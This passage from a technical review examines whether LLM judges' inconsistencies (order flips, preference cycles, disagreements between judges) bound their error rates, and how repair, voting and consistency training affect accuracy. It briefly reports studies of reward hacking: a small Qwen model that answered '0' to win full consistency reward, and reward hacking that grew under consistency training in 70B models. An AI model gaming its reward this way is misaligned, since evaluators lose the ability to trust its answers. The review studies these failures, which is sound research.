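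Some judges' cycles were more concentrated than that. On coherence, 4.1% of Mistral-Small's triples were cycles. If these had been scattered at random, about 90% of articles would have had at least one, but only half did. On its worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. Random verdicts would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20. Some clustering is expected, since one wrong verdict between summaries far apart in the ranking can create several cycles.

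These cycles prove very few errors. Each article has 28 pairs, so at least 1.2% of the winners are wrong if a third of articles contain a cycle, and at least 2.4% if two-thirds do.

Replacing a judge's ranking with the one nearest to its verdicts made little difference. Gupta and Kumar compared the rankings with human ratings of coherence using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently.

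| Judge | τ when ranking by wins | τ for the nearest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

Eight systems make 28 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes τ by 2/28, or 0.071. The gain for Llama and the loss for GPT-4o-mini each amount to a single pair. The test is too small to show whether repair helps or hurts.

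Mistral-Small's result is more informative because about 96% of its triples had no cycle, yet its ranking agreed with the human one on only 15 of the 28 pairs. Gupta and Kumar conclude from the failure of repair that cycles are sparse noise rather than a systematic bias. That may be true of the cycles, but Mistral-Small's main problem was that its fairly coherent ranking differed from the human one, and searching for a nearby consistent ranking can't correct that.

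The study's other measure of reliability uses scores instead of comparisons. Each judge rated summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers used half the human ratings to find a margin around the judge's score that would contain the human score at least 90% of the time. The prediction set for a new summary contains every score within that margin. With a margin of 1, a judge's score of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4} and a score of 5 gives {4, 5}.

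Gupta and Kumar report that wider sets tend to have larger errors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.576 over all judges and criteria. But for a given judge and criterion, the margin is the same for every summary, so the width depends only on how close the judge's score is to the end of the scale. Most of the correlation comes from differences between criteria. Within a single criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. The width is therefore a poor guide to which individual scores are wrong, and calculating it requires labels.

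The sets also don't show that cycles predict errors. Gupta and Kumar argue that the same criteria are unreliable by both measures. Fluency did have the most cycles on average and very wide sets. But consistency with the article had almost the same average cycle rate as coherence, about 2%, even though its sets were wider, averaging 4.8 of the five possible scores against 3.9 for coherence.

### How much do flips on close pairs cost a ranking?

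In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistency. People often use a judge to rank texts or systems, and most flips happen on pairs so close that getting them wrong hardly changes the ranking.

Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If A is stronger than B by a gap of Δ, the log-probabilities of the two verdicts differ by Δ. With a gap of 0.2, the right verdict is only about 1.2 times as likely as the wrong one, so a wrong verdict is unsurprising. With a gap of 3, the right verdict is 20 times as likely, so a wrong one is strong evidence of a problem with the judge.

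This shows how surprising an error is, not how much it changes the ranking. When every pair of texts is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the order of total wins. Reversing a verdict moves one win from one text to the other, whether the two are close or far apart.

Brocai and Becker have a better reason for thinking that errors on far pairs do more damage, which is that these errors push a text's win total in one direction. A text in the middle of the ranking has near neighbors on both sides. It will wrongly beat some slightly better texts and wrongly lose to some slightly worse ones, and these errors roughly cancel. For the best text, every distant text is worse, so each error on a far pair takes away a win. The worst text can only gain wins from such errors. The totals therefore move closer together, and less noise can put texts in the wrong order.

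The usual measure of success also gives little weight to small mistakes. In a ranking of 200 texts, swapping two neighbors lowers a perfect Spearman correlation by 0.0000015, while swapping two texts 100 places apart lowers it by 0.015, or 10,000 times as much.

Brocai and Becker illustrate the argument with a simulation. They drew the texts' strengths from a normal distribution, generated human verdicts from the Bradley-Terry model, and created judges that each agreed with exactly 60% of those verdicts. The judges differed only in how their disagreements were distributed, which ranged from evenly across all pairs to entirely on pairs of texts far apart in strength. The more a judge's disagreements fell on these far pairs, the worse its ranking matched the true one.

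The effect became smaller when the judges agreed with people more often, and when they chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing. Agreement of 60% is low for a judge that anyone would want to use. The simulation also varies the judges' agreement with people rather than their consistency, so the evidence against flip rates comes from the experiment with real judges.

### Six judges and two sets of texts

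Brocai and Becker needed texts with known gaps in quality, so they took 200 passages from CLEAR, where teachers had compared texts by how easily students could understand them, and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. Six small judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. Brocai and Becker then fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each judge's verdicts and calculated its Spearman correlation with the human ranking. The table gives the results for CLEAR, with the published consistency figures converted to flip rates.

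| Judge | Flip rate, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Farthest quarter of pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22% | 28% | 10% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 34% | 4% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21% | 30% | 8% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 16% | 27% | 3% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 91% | 54% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 43% | 4% | 0.830 |

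Judges flipped more often on close pairs than on far ones. Each judge made between 29% and 45% of its flips on the closest quarter of pairs, and between 4% and 17% on the farthest quarter. Gemma-3-12B flipped more than every judge except the smaller Gemma model, yet it produced the best ranking because it rarely flipped on far pairs.

Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of pairs, always toward the text it saw first. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.676 with the teachers' ranking, not significantly lower than GPT-5.4-nano's, even though GPT-5.4-nano flipped on only 22%. A pair that flips gives each text one win, so position bias largely cancels out, and the consistent verdicts were enough to recover a rough order.

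The example also supports the opposite conclusion, because Gemma-3-4B had both the highest flip rate and the worst ranking on each set of texts. A user who rejected it for its flips would have been right. It also flipped on more than half of the farthest pairs, so its inconsistency went well beyond close calls.

Brocai and Becker tested whether consistency is a good guide to ranking quality, treating each combination of judge and text set as one data point, for a total of 12. The intervals below use Fisher's method.

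| Measure of the judge | Correlation with ranking quality | Rough 95% interval | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency on all pairs | 0.559 | −0.02 to 0.86 | 0.198 |
| Consistency on close pairs | 0.245 | −0.38 to 0.72 | 0.892 |
| Consistency on far pairs | 0.897 | 0.67 to 0.97 | 0.001 |
| Share of contradictory triples | −0.608 | −0.88 to −0.05 | 0.174 |

Consistency on far pairs clearly predicted the quality of the ranking. The evidence that the other measures don't predict it is much weaker. A correlation of 0.559 would be useful if it were real, but with 12 points a test would detect a true correlation of that size only about half the time, even without correcting for multiple tests. Brocai and Becker used Holm's method to correct for testing five measures, which multiplies the smallest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on. Without the correction, the p-values were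 about 0.04 for contradictory triples and 0.07 for overall consistency.

Brocai and Becker acknowledge that the test has little power against moderate effects. They argue that a measure too weak to pass it is too noisy for choosing a judge, but 12 points are too few to establish that either. The correlation between overall consistency and ranking quality, calculated separately for each dataset from the published figures, was 0.37 on CLEAR and 0.83 on ASAP 2.0, with only six judges in each. The same six judges were used on both datasets, so the 12 points aren't independent and the intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

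### Wrong verdicts and good rankings

None of this refutes the bound, which concerns the share of wrong verdicts. Gemma-3-4B's 78% flip rate on CLEAR means that at least 39% of its verdicts were wrong, assuming no two texts were exactly equal in difficulty. Its ranking was still fairly good because averaging many verdicts removes much of the error.

Tied labels do matter for the essays in ASAP 2.0, since both essays had the same human score in 28% of the pairs. A flip on such a pair may not be an error if either winner is acceptable. On the remaining pairs, Gemma-3-4B flipped about 60% of the time, so at least 30% of its verdicts on essays with different scores were wrong.

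Which measure matters depends on what the verdicts are for. Someone who wants a rough ranking of texts that vary widely in quality can tolerate many errors on close pairs. Those errors matter more on a leaderboard of leading models, where most competitors are close, as Brocai and Becker point out. They also matter more when someone uses each verdict separately, for example as a training label.

Small gaps in quality are rare in some tasks. Two answers to a mathematics problem may look similar even though one is right and the other is wrong. Brocai and Becker expect their argument to matter less in such tasks. JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, so the flips that Shaik and colleagues found on it are hard to dismiss as close calls.

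Consistency on far pairs was the best predictor in the experiment, but it also depends on labels, because Brocai and Becker used human ratings to decide which pairs were far apart. A user without ratings could pair answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one and count flips on those pairs, but this assumes the stronger model usually gives the better answer, which is itself a kind of label.

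## Does removing a judge's contradictions make it more accurate?

Removing a judge's contradictions doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. If neither the verdicts nor the labels include ties, one verdict on each flipped pair is right and the other is wrong, so, as Shaik and colleagues point out, the judge's accuracies in the two orders add up to one on these pairs. Now suppose a coin toss picks one of the two answers as the winner in both orders. Both verdicts are right half the time and wrong half the time, so the expected number of errors is still one. Doing this for every flipped pair reduces the flip rate to zero without changing the expected error rate.

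The earlier judge, which flips on 40% of pairs and is wrong on 5% of the rest, has an error rate of 23%. The coin tosses leave the expected rate unchanged, though with 1,000 pairs chance typically moves the actual rate by about one percentage point. Before the tosses, the flips were enough to prove that at least 20% of the verdicts were wrong, but a swap test now detects none of the errors because every pair gets the same verdict in both orders.

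Consistent accuracy, the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders, is misleading here. It rises from 57% to 77%, even though a coin toss adds no information about the answers.

Many researchers record a tie for every flipped pair, which also removes the flips. If a tie counts as an error whenever the label isn't a tie, this judge's error rate rises from 23% to 43%. If ties get half credit, it stays at 23%. So a fair comparison would test any method that removes flips against a coin toss on the flipped pairs.

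### Replacing the verdicts with the nearest ranking

Cycles call for a different repair, which is to replace the verdicts with the ranking nearest to them. Let E be the number of errors before the repair and B the bound. The repair changes exactly B verdicts, and each change can remove at most one error or add at most one, so

E − B ≤ errors after repair ≤ E + B.

If the labels fit a ranking, B is no larger than E, so the repair at most doubles the errors. The repair also can't reduce the errors by more than B. Gemini-2.5-Pro's bound on Sage-Hard is 13.6%, so replacing its verdicts with the nearest rankings could raise or lower its error rate by at most 13.6 percentage points.

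Whether a repair makes a judge more accurate can depend entirely on labels the judge's owner doesn't have. For example, suppose a judge compares each pair of four answers once and prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, C to D, and D to A. Reversing the last verdict gives the ranking A > B > C > D, and no other single change produces a consistent ranking. If that ranking is correct, the repair removes the judge's only error. If the correct ranking is D > A > B > C, the judge was right to prefer D to A but wrong to prefer B and C to D, so the repair raises the number of errors from two to three.

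With three answers in a cycle, three rankings are equally near, and the repair has to pick one. If the judge made one error, a random pick fixes it a third of the time and adds a second error two-thirds of the time. If it made two errors, the odds are reversed. When errors are independent and each verdict is wrong with probability e, the expected number of errors in three verdicts changes by

e(1 − e)(1 − 2e) / 3,

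which is positive for any judge that does better than chance. At an error rate of 20%, random repair raises the rate to about 21%.

Repair works much better when there are many answers. The theorem on planted rankings described earlier shows that if errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, the error rate of the repaired verdicts approaches zero as answers are added, even if 20% of the raw verdicts are still wrong. If the judge is instead ranking by length with random errors, repair only brings its verdicts closer to the ranking by length. On SummEval, which has eight summaries per article, repair changed each judge's agreement with the human ranking by at most one pair.

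### Combining the two orders

Averaging probabilities over both orders can be more accurate than tossing a coin. The judge in the earlier Bradley-Terry example slightly preferred A but had a strong position bias, so it picked A 82% of the time when A came first and 38% when A came second. The average is 60%, so A wins. If position only adds a fixed bonus, the average always favors the answer the judge would prefer without the bonus. Accuracy on flipped pairs then depends on how often that preference is right.

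Liu and colleagues tested this averaging in a method that ranks summaries by asking a judge to compare them two at a time. Averaging over both orders raised the Spearman correlation between the rankings and human ratings of coherence for all five judges, by 0.012 to 0.041. The judges that flipped most improved most, which fits the idea that averaging corrects position bias. These correlations measure the accuracy of rankings, not of single verdicts.

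Averaging accuracy over both answer orders also guards against a misleading score. RRM-7B, a reward model tested in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), scored 75.8% on one benchmark with the answers in one order and 29.6% with the order reversed. Its average is about 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

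In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues add the judge's probability for each outcome (A wins, B wins or a tie) across both orders and choose the outcome with the largest total. Suppose a judge gives A 70%, B 20% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and A 35%, B 55% and a tie 10% when B comes first. The most likely verdict changes from A to B, but the totals are 1.05 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.2 for a tie, so the method chooses A. The table compares this method with a baseline that records a tie whenever the two orders disagree.

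| Judge | Sets of five answers with a contradiction | Verdicts matching the label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Both columns improve for every judge, but the baseline is easy to beat because its ties count as errors whenever the label has a winner. Deciding those pairs by coin toss would get about half of them right. Coin tosses would produce the largest gain, 6.85 points for Llama-3.2-3B, if the baseline had recorded such ties on 13.7% of pairs. For Llama-3.1-70B, 2.4% would be enough to match its gain. Small judges often flip on far more pairs than that, so the results don't show that the probabilities pick the right answer more often than chance on flipped pairs.

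*TrustJudge*'s second method keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method cut the share of contradictory sets of four from 20.3% to 6.6%. The main results compare it with the baseline only on contradictions.

### Voting over repeated runs

Running the same comparison many times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation by reinforcing the answer the judge already tends to pick, whether or not that answer is right. If a judge picks the right answer 60% of the time on some pair, the majority of 11 independent runs is right about 75% of the time. But if it picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

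Removing a judge's contradictions by majority vote can therefore raise or lower its error rate. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on 70% of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest. A single verdict is wrong 21.5% of the time. With a majority vote over unlimited verdicts, the judge's verdicts are consistent, but they are wrong on all the harder pairs, so its error rate rises to 30%.

Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, to recover a judge's majority verdict over 50 runs with 95% probability, and that questions with highly variable verdicts needed 15. The study had no gold labels, so these figures indicate how many runs a stable verdict needs, not how accurate that verdict is. A majority can also preserve a bias. Yagubyan found that most GPT-4o-mini runs chose the first-presented answer on 21 of 29 questions.

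The best evidence on accuracy comes from *J1*, in which Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to reason before giving a verdict. They compared a single verdict with the majority verdict of 32 runs on PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with answers that can be checked objectively. Voting made flips rarer and lowered the error rate from 40.2% to 38.7% for the 8B judge and from 30.4% to 29.6% for the 70B judge. The accuracy gains were uneven. The 8B judge's error rate on mathematics fell from 30.0% to 23.4%, while the 70B judge's error rate on instruction following stayed at about 33%.

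### Fitting a ranking to a round robin

To rank models, people often compare each one with a single baseline. If the judge's preferences contain cycles, the ranking can depend on which baseline they choose. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu and colleagues instead had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 20 models with one another and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the results, which give a ranking that can't contain a cycle.

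The new ranking agreed better with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964, and Kendall's τ from 0.821 to 0.863. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the rise in τ means the ranking put 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17.

Removing cycles probably doesn't explain this gain. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the models after averaging over both orders and all the questions. The sizes of the preferences still didn't fit together as the Bradley-Terry model requires, a weaker inconsistency that can also make a ranking depend on the baseline. But a round robin also uses ten times as many matchups as a comparison with one baseline, and more data would improve the ranking even if every preference fitted the model.

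The researchers also propose a tournament that places a new model by matching it with models of similar strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes five matchups instead of 20, and the rankings are nearly identical.

### Rubrics, panels and reasoning

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges contradict themselves partly because they apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. They had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0% of their starting values.

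"Does a Pairwise Judge's Inconsistency Set a Lower Bound on Its Error Rate?" does not measure how removing a judge's contradictions affects its accuracy. A fixed rubric can make a judge consistent without making it right. If the question asks for a short reply and the rubric rewards detail, the judge will reliably prefer the wrong answers.

The same gap affects their other experiments, all of which measured only inconsistency:

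- **Fine-tuning.** Five of six judges trained on evaluation data flipped less on Sage-Hard than the models they started from, with IPI 21% to 35% lower. For the sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, IPI rose by 10%.
- **Panels.** Combining three strong judges lowered IPI on Sage-Hard by 2% compared with the best member, and combining three weaker ones lowered it by 4%. The weaker panel did better on Sage-Easy, where IPI fell by 13% and TOV by 15%.
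- **Debates.** When copies of Qwen3-4B debated before judging, IPI on Sage-Hard rose from 0.386 to 0.651. For Qwen3-30B it fell from 0.649 to 0.518, but that starting value is odd, because the study's main results give the same judge an IPI of 0.413.

The correlation across the study's thirteen judges doesn't show that removing a judge's contradictions makes it more accurate. Differences in capability may explain the correlation, and giving a model a rubric doesn't make it more capable.

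Liu and colleagues did measure both effects. They tested ten models on three tasks, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The tasks were judging the coherence of summaries, judging the relevance of search results, and putting events in order. The table shows averages over the ten models, calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Sets of five without a cycle | Agreement with human labels |
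|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90.8% → 64.1% | 65.6% → 65.5% |
| Search results | 87.2% → 72.4% | 61.0% → 59.7% |
| Order of events | 92.8% → 69.6% | 68.4% → 62.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced many more cycles on every task. On summaries, average accuracy didn't change, and Llama-2-13B's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 66.6% while its share of sets without a cycle fell from 86.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy fell on the event-ordering task, where the labels are more objective. So, depending on the task, a large drop in consistency came with either no change in accuracy or a loss of up to six points.

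### Training on consistent preferences

Researchers have also tried to remove contradictions from the data used to train judges. Liu and colleagues reversed 10% of a set of human comparisons of summaries to simulate careless annotators. They ranked the summaries by wins minus losses and replaced these comparisons with a larger set that fitted the ranking. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the noisy comparisons and another on the replacement set.

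| Training data | Sets of five without a cycle | Flip rate | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 29.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 11.6% | 70.3% |
| Repaired comparisons | 95.4% | 8.8% | 70.1% |

Ordinary training on noisy labels improved both consistency and accuracy. Repairing the labels then improved only consistency. If the error rate is the average over both orders, the share of pairs wrong in both orders rose from 23.9% to 25.5%. Choosing at random on the pairs whose verdicts stopped changing with the order would have raised it to 25.3%. With only 200 test instances, the match may be luck, but the experiment gives no evidence that repair did better than random choice.

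Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, filtered a teacher model's verdicts instead. They removed about a fifth of the verdicts, those that conflicted with a ranking built from the answers' wins, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. The share of answers involved in a contradiction was 50.5%, compared with 64.3% after training on all the verdicts. Removing a random fifth had little effect, so the reduction came from the choice of which verdicts to remove. Agreement with human labels rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a gain that could easily be chance with about 650 test questions. A much larger gain may be hard to achieve, since the paper cites agreement of only 65.7% among the human annotators.

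*J1* reports a larger test that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces verdicts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Whitehouse and colleagues first rewarded each correct verdict, then tried rewarding verdicts only if the judge was correct in both orders. They also trained a judge that scores each answer separately, so its verdict can't depend on their order, but it can give two answers equal scores. The table shows the 8B judges' results on the part of PPE with objectively correct answers (about 12,700 pairs).

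| Judge | Flips or equal scores | Right in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| Reward for each correct verdict | 36.8% | 39.1% | 58.8% |
| Reward only if both orders are correct | 28.7% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Separate scores | 9.4% | 53.8% | 58.5% |

The last figure in the table gives half credit for equal scores. By that measure, the three trained judges have almost the same accuracy, even though the first flipped on 37% of pairs and the last gave equal scores on only 9%. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that separate scores do better on consistent accuracy, but coin tosses would produce the same pattern. For the 70B judges, the half-credit calculation gives 71.9% for separate scores and 72.6% for pairwise verdicts.

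This reward needs labels, despite being called a consistency reward. The reward in *FairJudge* (2026) also needs them, since it compares a judge's output with reference answers. *J4R* (2025) trains a judge to ignore the order of the answers while also rewarding correct outcomes, and reports improvements in both consistency and accuracy. In such experiments, the labels may cause the gain in accuracy.

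### Rewarding consistency without labels

If a judge is rewarded only for consistency, any fixed rule for ranking answers earns the maximum reward, whether the rule is right or wrong. A judge that always picks the longer answer would earn the maximum even if the reward covered repeated prompts, swaps and cycles.

Choosing a judge by its consistency can also favor one that is consistent but inaccurate. Suppose someone writes 100 prompts for one model and keeps the prompt with the lowest flip rate. If one prompt happens to make the model judge by word count, that prompt will win. Consistency may track accuracy across ordinary judges because capable models tend to have both, but a search for the highest consistency score also favors candidates that are consistent for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

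Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability p, and training rewards each verdict that matches the majority of several runs. If p is above one half, A is usually in the majority, so picking A is rewarded more on average. Training therefore raises p. This makes a majority for A even more likely, so p keeps rising until the judge always picks A. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives a model toward its own most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. If each pair could be trained separately, the final error rate would be the same as from a majority vote over unlimited runs, so the error rate of the judge in the earlier example would rise from 21.5% to 30%.

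In real training, an update on one pair also changes the model's behavior on other prompts, which can spread a good habit or a shortcut. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a shortcut from science questions. After prolonged training on majority votes, a small Qwen model reached the correct result in its reasoning on two unrelated problems, then gave "0" as its final answer to both. Every run agreed, so it received the full reward.

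*From the Inside Out* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in competition mathematics, where training on majority votes raised agreement between runs without a matching rise in accuracy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied models with known flaws, including reward hacking, which means exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing the task. Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. With 70-billion-parameter models, no run showed a reduction, and reward hacking rose by 23% on average. The paper suggests that larger models may carry out such strategies more coherently, so the behavior survives changes to the prompt.

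Unlike these experiments, *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained pairwise judges, and its results are the strongest evidence that rewarding consistency can improve accuracy. The method runs a judge eight times on each pair and averages the verdicts. It then adds the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds and uses the sign of the total as the new label. The judge earns a reward for verdicts that match this label and a small bonus when its written explanations resemble one another. The training uses no human labels.

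The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks. It leaves out JudgeBench because the study reports consistent accuracy there, and that measure would rise even if flips were settled at random.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on RMB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Majority vote of current runs | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Human labels | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| *ConsistRM* | 77.7% | 79.1% |

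*ConsistRM* did slightly better than training on human labels. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 74.7% with *ConsistRM*, 74.5% with human labels and 73.2% without training. A plain majority vote helped much less, and it made the 8B judge worse on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Liang and colleagues argue that labels from earlier rounds keep the judge from settling too quickly on its own early mistakes. Since those labels also come from the judge, they can't correct a mistake the judge made from the start.

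A judge's accuracy before training probably matters a great deal. These judges were already right on about three-quarters of pairs, so most of their majority verdicts were correct. A judge that starts with a strong wrong preference would train on mostly wrong labels for the pairs that preference affects. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several safeguards for this kind of training and concludes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still haven't settled when training without labels works.

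The length of training also matters. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that majority-vote rewards on mathematics problems at first improved a model about as much as rewards for correct answers did. The model's accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level, but it could collapse with longer training. This collapse can't be detected from the model's agreement with itself, because the reward keeps increasing that agreement. A small set of labeled problems was enough to determine when to stop training.

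## What do several judges or a few labels add to the bound?

A judge that never contradicts itself may still contradict another judge. Suppose two judges each give one verdict on every pair, and neither the verdicts nor the labels include ties. On each pair where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On every other pair, both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on a share D of pairs and are both wrong on a share w, their error rates add up to

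e₁ + e₂ = D + 2w.

The sum is therefore at least D, and at least one judge is wrong on at least D/2 of the pairs. The half-of-flips rule is the same result, with the two judges replaced by one model that reads each pair in both orders. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves the identity for any group of classifiers that choose between two labels. If ties are possible, the sum is still at least D, but both judges can be wrong on a pair where they disagree.

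### Consistent judges that disagree

Suppose one judge's verdicts all follow the ranking A > B > C > D > E, and another's all follow C > B > A > D > E. Neither judge ever flips or produces a cycle, so each has a bound of zero. But they disagree on three of the ten pairs (A and B, A and C, and B and C). Between them they have made at least three errors, so one judge is wrong on at least two pairs, or 20%.

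With more judges, we can pool all the verdicts and find the ranking that disagrees with the fewest. That number of disagreements is a lower bound on the judges' total errors. Suppose three judges are each consistent but have the rankings from Condorcet's paradox: A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. They split two to one on every pair, so at least three of their nine verdicts are wrong. The majority verdicts form a cycle, so every ranking disagrees with at least four verdicts. The judges' average error rate is therefore at least 44%.

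The disagreement rate D doesn't show which judge is less accurate. The judge that always picks the longer answer and the one that always picks the shorter disagree on every pair, so D is 100% on both parts of LLMBar. Yet the longer-answer judge is more accurate on the Natural pairs, and the shorter-answer judge is more accurate on the Neighbor pairs.

### Alarms that need no labels

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel has developed a way to detect a bad judge from the judges' totals alone. The user sets a required accuracy, such as 50% on each type of label, and the method checks whether any answer key would let every judge meet it. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, introduced a version for two labels. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extended it to pairwise judges that can declare ties.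 It works as follows:

1. Count how many times each judge chose A, chose B and declared a tie.
2. List every possible makeup of the answer key. For 25 pairs and three labels, there are 351.
3. For each makeup, work out how many verdicts of each kind a judge could have got right. A judge that declared three ties can't have been right about more than three, and its right and wrong verdicts must add up to the totals from the first step.
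4. If every makeup leaves at least one judge below the required accuracy on some label, raise the alarm.

The alarm has no false positives as long as a correct answer key exists. Checking every case could take a long time on a large test, but a linear program can do the calculation in less than a second, according to *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, the guide to Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software.

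Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 pairs from MT-Bench and two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators. The creators chose A 5 times, chose B 10 times and declared 10 ties, while GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. (The September 2025 paper swaps the two graders' totals.) *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (October 2025) reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46%.

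The published totals don't support that figure. The following answer key lets both graders do much better.

| Correct label | Pairs in the key | Creators right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
| B | 15 | 10 (67%) | 15 (100%) |
| Tie | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) |

With this key, both graders are at least two-thirds accurate on every label, and the key also fits the September paper's count of how often each combination of verdicts occurred. No key puts both graders above two-thirds on every label, because such a key could contain at most five A's, 14 B's and four ties, which is only 23 pairs. So the alarm goes off only if the required accuracy is above about 67%.

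Knowing something about the answer key makes the alarm more sensitive. The real key, taken from the human experts' majority votes, contained seven ties. GPT-4 declared only three ties, so it got at most 43% of the seven right, and requiring 50% accuracy on ties would have set off the alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggest using such information where it exists.

Totals also miss some disagreements. Two judges that each choose A ten times and declare ten ties have identical totals, even if one declares a tie whenever the other chooses A. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that detecting this requires comparing the verdicts pair by pair. In the MT-Bench example, the graders disagreed on nine of the 25 pairs, so they made at least nine errors between them. One actually made 11 errors and the other made 10.

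Setting a requirement for each label is also awkward for pairwise judges, because the choice of which answer to call A is arbitrary. Renaming the answers in some pairs changes the totals and can set off or silence the alarm, even though no preference has changed and the disagreement rate D stays the same.

Neither method can reveal an error that all the judges share. If two judges always prefer the longer answer, D is zero and the alarm does not go off, because both would score perfectly against an answer key made of their verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel states this limit and compares the alarm to a smoke detector, which can show that something is wrong but not what caused it.

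### Judges that make the same mistakes

How much error goes undetected depends on how often the judges are wrong on the same pairs. If two judges have the same error rate e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then on average

D/2 = e(1 − e)(1 − ρ).

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and this is the earlier formula for flips. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The judges were 91–93% accurate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, the formula gives two judges with an 8% error rate a bound of 3.2%, less than half their actual error rate. If their errors were independent, the bound would be 7.4%.

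Choosing judges from different providers didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, 0.40 between Gemini models, and only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. But the open-weight judges were right on only about two-thirds of pairs, so most of the errors revealed by their disagreements with frontier judges are probably theirs.

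Both this study and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, summarize the overlap as an effective number of judges. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven model families classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the formula gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 judges. The figure for a pairwise task from RewardBench was 2.0. This figure describes how much the panel's average error rate would vary by chance. It doesn't mean that so few judges could replace the panel. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about their own ten judges, which counted as 3.5.

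All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine verdicts were unanimous, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong by that standard. No test of disagreement could have detected those errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct labels.

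Part of the apparent overlap in the judges' errors can come from the labels. Han and Kim found that three judges from different providers all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each comparison had only one vote, so careless votes may explain some of this. They also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which, when twelve judges were unanimous, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. This is less of a problem for Kohli's labels, because an average over 100 people is much less noisy than one person's vote.

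### Labeling only the steady pairs

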